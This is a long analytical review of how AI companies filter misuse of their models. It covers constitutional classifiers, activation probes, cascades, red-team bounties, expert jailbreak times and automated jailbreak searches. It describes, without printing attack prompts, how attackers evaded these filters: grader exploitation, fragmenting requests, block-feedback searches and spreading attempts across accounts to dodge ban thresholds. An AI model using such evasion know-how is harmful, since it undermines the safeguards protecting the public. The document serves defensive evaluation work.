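The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its thresholds put robustness first. With an improved method applied to the same rules, the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.74%. The improvements were mainly a longer list of harmless content, recalibrated thresholds and more augmentation. The chemical-weapons filter added refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19, so the rate is uncertain by roughly half its value either way.

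The classifiers block chemistry questions more often than general traffic. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the unguarded model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase on general traffic. The filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally had fewer of these false alarms at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them to the classifier's limited grasp of chemistry. That is plausible, but advanced chemistry also overlaps more with weapons work, which a better classifier would not change.

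To estimate the 23.7% overhead, the researchers took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They multiplied the tokens each model would process by Anthropic's public prices, assuming efficient caching and classification of whole replies. Both classifiers were the same size, so the input classifier, which reads 97% of the tokens, accounts for nearly all the overhead. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the guarded model, which would have nearly doubled the cost.

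### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Anthropic's later testing found that a classifier that reads replies without their prompts can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the reply begins, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the whole conversation each time. Caching avoids reprocessing the conversation for every batch.

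The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. It took about 50% more compute to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, since a larger model had to process the replies, but human red teamers found it harder to break.

To cut the cost, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the final judgment. If the small classifier is wrong about a harmless exchange, the user doesn't notice, so its threshold can be low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. The cost per exchange is

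total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Taking the large classifier's cost as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer model and faster software, which cut compute threefold without the cascade. The cascade contributed less than a factor of two because its first stage still had to read everything. Further savings would require a first stage that uses almost no compute.

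A cascade also gives an attacker a weaker target. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn that an attacker who can reliably get a prompt past the first stage, which uses less compute, avoids the second.

### Reading the model's own activations

An activation probe reuses computation that the guarded model has already done on the conversation. It multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results, which takes far less computation than running another language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

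In their 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared ways to detect prompts about biological weapons with little extra compute by reusing the guarded model's own computation. A probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but not as well as one that used 9%. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer was about as accurate as using a classifier with 25% of the model's compute. As the first stage of a cascade, either method reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The study did not test direct attempts to evade these detectors. About 4,000 of the test attacks were transformed versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and another 2,500 came from red teamers who had been attacking a different system.

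The second-generation probe has to score a reply as the model writes it, although each training label describes a whole exchange. Let ψ_t be the model's activations at token t, joined across all layers. The probe computes a score

z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

where W and b are learned. Training first averages the scores over the last M tokens,

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M,

with M = 16. One stray high score then can't condemn a whole exchange. If a token scores 10 and the 15 before it score −4 each, the average is −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. Without averaging, the probability would be above 99.9%.

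Training then weights each token's loss by a softmax of the averaged scores:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ over s of exp(z̄_s / τ),

loss = Σ over t of w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)),

where τ is 1. A larger τ would make the weights more equal. The table works through a six-token exchange, with M = 2 to keep it short.

| Token | Score | Average of last two | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
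|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | under 0.01% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | under 0.01% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 26.8% | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 72.7% | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| Weighted loss | | | | 0.01 | 5.71 |
| Unweighted average | | | | 1.48 | 2.48 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to score the innocent opening low and the harmful ending high. An unweighted average would still penalize it for the opening. Where harmful and harmless exchanges share the same opening, that penalty pushes the probe towards a 50% score on harmless text. The weighted loss barely counts the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the same high scores are false alarms, and the weighted loss penalizes them more than twice as heavily as the unweighted average does. This weighting suits a filter that stops the reply at its first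 alarm.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attacks were not used in training. With each classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe beat the cascade's small classifier and almost matched the larger one. Averaging and weighting each helped, and combining them helped most. The attack success rate was about 1.4% with activations from all layers and consistently higher with fewer layers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that the WildChat flag rate does not show.

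### Combining the probe with a classifier

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives a jailbreak a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, which on its own would mean a 27% chance that it is harmful. The final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.2, or 77%. If the classifier had given it −5, a confident rating of harmless, the final score would be −0.6, or 35%. Each score can therefore correct the other. The exact weights matter little, because equal weights were close to the best in the researchers' tests.

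Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. When two detectors each miss 3% of attacks, both miss only 0.09% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe and the classifier agreed less than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also cut the attack success rate much more than combining two classifiers.

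They do not establish why. The probe and the classifier trained on much the same data, so the difference probably lies in what each one reads. The classifier forms its own representation of the text, while the probe uses the representation inside the guarded model, which is larger and has already computed information about the request to answer it. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Tests of circuit breakers give reason for caution about this argument, since attackers found text that led to harmful answers without triggering a defense tied to the activations. One advantage of a probe is that retraining it does not change the guarded model.

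On the fixed set of red-team exchanges, a cascade of this kind was more robust than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. In practice, the computation it needs depends on how much traffic the probe sends to the classifier. From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

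### Refusals and costs compared

| System | Refusals | Traffic measured | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2024) | about 44% | Claude.ai | Classifiers as large as the guarded model |
| Prototype's rules, improved method | about 1.74% | Claude.ai | Not given |
| Chemical-weapons filter (January 2025) | 0.38% added | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 23.7% of the guarded model's cost |
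| First-generation design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% | Production traffic | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Production traffic | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Production traffic | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier (December 2025) | 0.050% | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 3.5 |

The last four computation figures are relative to the rebuilt first-generation system, not the guarded model. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% computation if it ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. This is consistent with the final system's 3.5% figure if the rebuilt system still used 23.7% as much computation as the guarded model, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

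The refusal rates are harder to compare. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 0.38% counts only the refusals added by a filter for chemical weapons, in a small sample. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged over a month on a newer model, by a filter that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rebuilt first-generation design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so the probe mainly reduced compute.

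A service with a million queries a day would still block about 500 of them at a rate of 0.05%, compared with 3,800 at 0.38%. The production figures for the second generation don't include a separate rate for scientists, who had the most false alarms in the first generation.

### Similar systems at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained theirs on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the usual designs failed on long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over every token misses a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Their solution scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

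The table compares their main probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
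| Ten-token-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The new probe solved the long-prompt problem and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model, but it still missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The techniques also raise false alarms far more often than Anthropic's, although the two companies used different test sets and Google DeepMind chose a difficult subject, in which attackers and defenders ask nearly the same questions.

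In Google DeepMind's cascade, a probe score below a lower threshold clears the prompt, a score above an upper threshold flags it, and only prompts that score in between go to a language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange but can't block one by itself. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. The cascade reads only prompts, and Kramár and colleagues leave replies to future work. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

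OpenAI's monitor for biological weapons also has two tiers. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic is easier to detect than a jailbreak, and a topic check is probably harder to evade, but it sends all biology questions to the second tier, including those from students.

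OpenAI combines its monitors with changes to the model's training. According to its system card for GPT-5, choosing between full help and outright refusal works poorly in fields such as biology, because the model can often answer a question safely at a general level. The company therefore trains its models to give these general answers. For cybersecurity, the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a conversation monitor alongside safety training, enforcement against individual users and wider access for trusted users. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, so all three companies now read their models' activations to detect misuse.

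## Human red teaming of the classifiers

The main automated test of constitutional classifiers used jailbreaks that Anthropic had generated in advance, but a person can see what the filter blocks and try something else. Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to attack its classifiers in a private program in 2024, a public demo in February 2025 and further programs for later designs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also attacked the classifiers and other companies' defenses, and times how long its experts take.

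### The 2024 bounty program

Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. They ran it through HackerOne, which organizes such programs. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including university professors, contractors experienced in testing language models, and motivated newcomers. They count 183 of these people as active because each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filter at least three times.

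The prototype classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000. A reply counted if it scored at least half as many rubric points as an average answer from a helpful-only model. For most of the program, participants learned which of their replies had counted and could resubmit once. Someone trying to build a weapon would get no such feedback, so in this respect the test was harder on the classifiers than real misuse would be.

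Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent red teaming from usage logs. They divided each participant's log into blocks of fixed length and added up the blocks in which the participant had used the system. They then calibrated the totals against a survey that paid participants $50 per response to report their own hours. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries matches the bottom of that interval. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

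Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's replies, and nine answered more than six at that level. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required replies as detailed as the helpful-only model's. No report met it on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six across all their reports.

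One participant's report at first seemed to contain answers to all the questions. Anthropic had deployed the filter incorrectly, so participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had done its job. That is fair as a test of the classifier, but an attacker would not care which part of the system failed. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

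The best reports mostly exploited the grader, with reworded questions and padded replies. Two well-known universal techniques, which work on unfiltered models without disguising the harmful intent, did not appear among the successes. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grader was the weakest part of their test, and that many high-scoring replies were much less useful than their scores implied. The count of nine reports therefore probably overstates how much dangerous material the model released. But the payment rule may also have concealed weaknesses in the classifiers, because participants were paid for replies with half the detail an unguarded model would give and had little reason to look for stronger jailbreaks.

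The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. When an answer needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count as a success, only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. The program might have ended differently if all ten questions had been like the easiest one. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

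To connect the result to real harm, Sharma and colleagues returned to their model of a multi-step process. Based on the most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a partial one at the other 40%. If a partial answer counts as half detailed, the chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The chance of finishing all 50 steps is then about two in a million, compared with 8% for someone with full answers at every step. Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes no retries and no other help.

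Participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, but one could still exist. If they had found them at an average rate of one per 1,600 hours, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. The prototype was also a much stricter filter than a company could deploy.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from February 3 to February 10, 2025. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each reply with an unguarded model's answer and told the participant whether the reply passed. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

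According to Anthropic, 339 participants took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each. Exactly 339 people also passed the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who didn't.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that the team had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last question only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but no single strategy produced them all. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

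The automated grader made mistakes here too. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic fixed the errors and regraded the two participants who had stopped at the last level.

According to Anthropic, the demo was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter and retrain the classifiers.

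Other features made the demo harder than real misuse. Participants had one week to answer eight fixed questions, so getting stuck on one could stop them. A real attacker could take months, skip what they already knew, look up a missing answer elsewhere or use several jailbreaks. The demo probably overstates the danger from a novice, because a novice could not tell a good answer from a bad one without the grader. It is less informative about a well-resourced group with its own chemists, which could check the answers and would not face a deadline.

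Participants in the public demo found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and the invited red teamers found none in 4,720. These results are compatible with both groups having the same rate of discovery per hour, so they don't show that the public was better at finding universal jailbreaks. If the rates were equal, a single discovery would have come from the demo 44% of the time.

### Four systems compared

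In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on red teaming of four systems: a rebuilt version of the first generation, the exchange classifier, the two-stage cascade, and the final system, which combines a probe with a classifier. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight CBRN questions. Because some systems received more red teaming than others, they compared vulnerabilities per query. They counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes.

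The last column of the table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
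| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of finding exactly k is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. For the final system, k is 1. The upper end of the interval is the μ at which the probability of finding one or none is 2.5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57, and dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million. The lower end is the μ at which the probability of finding one or more is 2.5%.

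All four intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show whether two rates differ. The first-generation design and the final system together received 893,000 queries and produced 14 vulnerabilities, and the final system received 22% of the queries. If both had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of occurring in the final system, and the probability of one or none of the 14 occurring there would be 15%. The next table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

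| Comparison | Vulnerabilities | Probability of a gap this large if the rates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier against first generation | 2 against 13 | 25% |
| Cascade against first generation | 5 against 13 | 11% |
| Final system against first generation | 1 against 13 | 15% |
| Final system against cascade | 1 against 5 | 51% |
| All three later systems together against first generation | 8 against 13 | 4.5% |

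These are one-sided probabilities, which count only gaps in favor of the newer system. Doubling them, the usual way to allow for a gap in either direction, gives 9% for the last row. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that the later designs as a group, with a rate less than half as high, are harder to break than the first generation. They don't support ranking the later designs against one another. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but a gap like the one between it and the cascade would arise by chance about half the time if the two were equally robust. If their true rates were 5.1 and 8.8, telling them apart reliably would take roughly eight million queries on each, 40 times as many as the final system received.

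The intervals understate the uncertainty because discoveries are not independent, since one skilled person may submit several related attacks. The effort behind each query also varies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of work on the final system, which comes to 114 queries an hour and suggests that many participants were using scripts.

The tests also changed. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their rubrics for practice. They raised the top bounty to $35,000, added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail in the unguarded model's answers, and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better information and more money should have made attackers more effective, and so made the test harder for the later systems. The lower rewards for partial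 attacks may have made it easier, since participants had less reason to report an attack that answered, for example, six questions.

The guarded models differed too. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Still, the model affects what an attacker gets. They used Claude Opus 4 and the GPQA science questions to test two attacks that hide a request in pieces and disguise the reply. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, where guessing gives 25%. The rubric measures how much detail a reply contains, so an attack can count as a high-risk vulnerability even if many of the details are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a better attack may reduce accuracy very little, because the loss varied so much between these two.

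Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the successful attacks took to find. Four of the 13 attacks on the first-generation design answered all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also answered all eight, after 100 hours. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, which they call the highest minimum time of the four systems. Comparing minimums is misleading when the numbers of attacks differ this much. If attack times on every system followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 attacks would on average take a little over two hours, and a single attack would take 30.

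Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the rebuilt first-generation design, while those in the 2024 program found none against the prototype. The prototype blocked far more harmless traffic than the rebuilt version, which probably explains part of its robustness. The later participants also had eight questions instead of ten, larger rewards and another year of published jailbreaks to draw on.

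Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert red teamers outside the program found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system, but do not say who broke the cascade. A bounty program therefore tests a system only against its own participants and cannot rule out success by a more specialized team.

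### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) published times come from specialists who look for universal jailbreaks full-time. Xander Davies, who works on its red team, says the team has found attacks on constitutional classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them. AISI reports that the universal jailbreaks it finds yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A skilled attacker can therefore largely avoid the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

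| Model | Forbidden category | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models (2024–2025) | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's talk (2025) | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

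The 40-fold improvement that AISI reports comes from the first two rows. In the 10-minute case, the experts only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, while the later model required a new one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop something similar. Progress has been uneven between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares recent models from different developers and reports that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some and about five hours for others.

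The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's system card for that model. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including those that the model carried out as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final setup stopped the attack because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of the public record, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the successor model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive grey-box access, so they could see more of the system than an ordinary user can. The trade publication Forkast adds that the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

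The drop from seven hours to six does not show a decline in security, because the earlier figure is for biology and the later one is for cyberattacks, which are harder to filter. These times also depend on the attacker's skill. Davies calls them a rough metric and says that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress, so the time could stay constant even as defenses improve. Automation also affects the measure. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

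The time experts need to jailbreak a model and the cost of doing it automatically can give different impressions of its robustness. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. AISI's experts nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI may have blocked those attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests, or the experts may have used adaptive attacks that FAR.AI's toolkit lacks.

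### One category or many

Davies's talk gives the clearest evidence that a developer can defend a bounded category much better than everything else. The same experts took about 30 times as long to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse as for other harmful content. AISI explains that some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, may cover only one category and leave the others much more accessible. Even within a category, AISI found some malicious requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

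In 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a public competition that tested this wider range. People attacked AI agents in many situations with a range of malicious requests, whereas Gray Swan's 2024 contest had used a short list of requests to chatbots. AISI then measured how often a selection of the successful attacks worked on each model and compared the results with the models' GPQA scores. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but according to Davies the gain was far smaller than the 40-fold difference in expert time.

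The competition measured the average success rate of attacks over many forbidden behaviors, while Anthropic's classifier bounties tested whether one strategy could unlock a single narrow field. A model with a strong filter for chemical weapons but only ordinary refusal training for fraud, for example, could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

Anthropic's headline results concern jailbreaks that work on every question. On the day the 2024 results came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection.

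The results partly support him. Nine reports described jailbreaks that drew answers to at least seven of the ten questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model, and the statement that no universal jailbreak emerged does not count them. Anthropic's later definition of a high-risk vulnerability partly answers his objection, since it includes an attack that gets answers to six questions out of eight.

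The counterargument is that severe harm takes many steps. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks with an AI agent take dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. The exponential rise holds if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but if the attacker can keep the progress made so far, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology. It expects that an attacker would need repeated help with problems as they arise, and that frequent refusals or account bans would get in the way. It also expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

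A partial jailbreak matters more when an attacker can do more with a single answer. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the government issued an export control directive after it learned of the report. Nobody had to show that the method worked on most questions in the field before it had serious consequences. One working exploit can be useful to an attacker by itself, whereas one good answer about a chemical weapon still leaves all the other steps to complete.

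## Automated attacks on classifiers and monitoring across requests

People led the attacks in Anthropic's bounty programs, but automated searches have also beaten filters that withstood earlier attacks. Such a search can take hundreds of thousands of requests. The filter blocks many of them, and the provider can use those blocks to detect the search.

### Two automated attacks

In February 2026, UK AISI announced a program that sends requests to a guarded model. Its only feedback is whether the system blocked each request, which any customer can see. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the program produced universal jailbreaks for biological misuse against two deployed filters. The table shows the average share of specific technical details that the answers contained, on questions the search had not used. Without the attack, both scores were 0%.

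| | Anthropic's constitutional classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Date of the version tested | November 27, 2025 | November 6–7, 2025 |
| Requests sent | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with basic efforts to draw out fuller answers | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with the same efforts | 94.3% |

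The two question sets differed, so the scores don't show which filter is stronger. The search targeted only the filters. To get past each model's own refusals, AISI used a simple jailbreak that people had already found.

The dollar figures exclude labor. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

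Anthropic began testing its combined probe and classifier on live traffic four days after the date in the table, so the attack was probably run against an earlier design. A newer filter did no better when Anthropic repeated the attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the attack evaded the latest deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and that the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on science tests.

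The other attack came from FAR.AI's *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), which built a defense from open models, with one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply. This defense held earlier automated attacks to 0% on a set of clearly dangerous requests, but the new attack succeeded 71% of the time. The attacker could send text and see which component had blocked it, as customers of Claude Opus 4 could at the time. A version developed entirely on a stand-in system succeeded against the target 33% of the time.

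McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that the defense refused 15% of harmless requests. This favored the defender, because no commercial service could accept that many refusals. But the classifiers were general-purpose models prompted with a few examples, so the 71% doesn't show how well the attack would work against a filter that a company has trained for one category.

### Counting blocks on one account

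AISI doubts that a defense can fully stop its attack by judging one interaction at a time. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. AISI ran its search on accounts exempt from bans. On a standard account, the repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban.

A simple version of this monitoring counts blocks per account. Anthropic's latest system flagged 0.05% of live queries, so someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests should expect 0.5 blocks. If blocks are independent, the probability of ten or more is

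Σ over k from 10 to 1,000 of C(1000, k) × 0.0005^k × 0.9995^(1000 − k) ≈ 1.6 × 10^−10,

or 1.6 in ten billion, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests the filter blocks. In a service with a million such users, a rule that flags any account with ten blocks would almost certainly never flag an innocent one.

In practice, blocks are not independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects every day. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers added about nine times as many refusals on chemistry conversations as on general traffic. If that ratio still holds, a chemist's block rate is about 0.45%. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses could have a much higher rate. The last two rates in the table are assumptions.

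| User | Block rate | Expected blocks in 1,000 requests | Probability of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.6 in ten billion |
| Chemist | 0.45% | 4.5 | 1.7% |
| Scientist near a forbidden topic | 1% | 10 | 54% |
| Biologist working on dangerous viruses | 2% | 20 | 99.5% |

Suppose one in a thousand of the million users is a biologist, and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of biologists' requests. These 1,000 biologists account for only 4% of all blocks, but the ten-block rule flags about 995 of them and hardly any average users. Almost all of its false alarms therefore fall on the users with the best reasons to ask about biology.

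Blocks also tend to come several in a row. Someone whose question is blocked will often reword it and try again, and an exchange classifier rereads the whole conversation, so one suspicious passage can trigger it again on the next message. Some jobs consist largely of tasks that filters misjudge. LatchBio makes software for biologists, and its test *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* found that open filters seem to block certain routine laboratory tasks more than others. In the company's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

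A provider could raise the limit to 100 blocks, which the biologist in the table would practically never reach. But that would make it easier to spread a search over many accounts. If the filter blocked half of the 660,000 requests in AISI's search, an attacker who abandoned each account one block short of the limit would need about 36,700 accounts with a limit of ten, and about 3,300 with a limit of 100. If each new account cost a dollar, the cost of the attack would rise from $330 to about $37,000 with a limit of ten, and to about $3,700 with a limit of 100.

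A better rule would consider how similar the requests are, how fast they arrive and what share are blocked, as well as the count. An automated search sends thousands of closely related requests faster than a person could, and the filter probably blocks a far larger share of them than of a scientist's questions.

### Linking requests across accounts

Counting blocks per account works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker can switch between accounts and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. A provider can also group requests by content, whichever account they come from.

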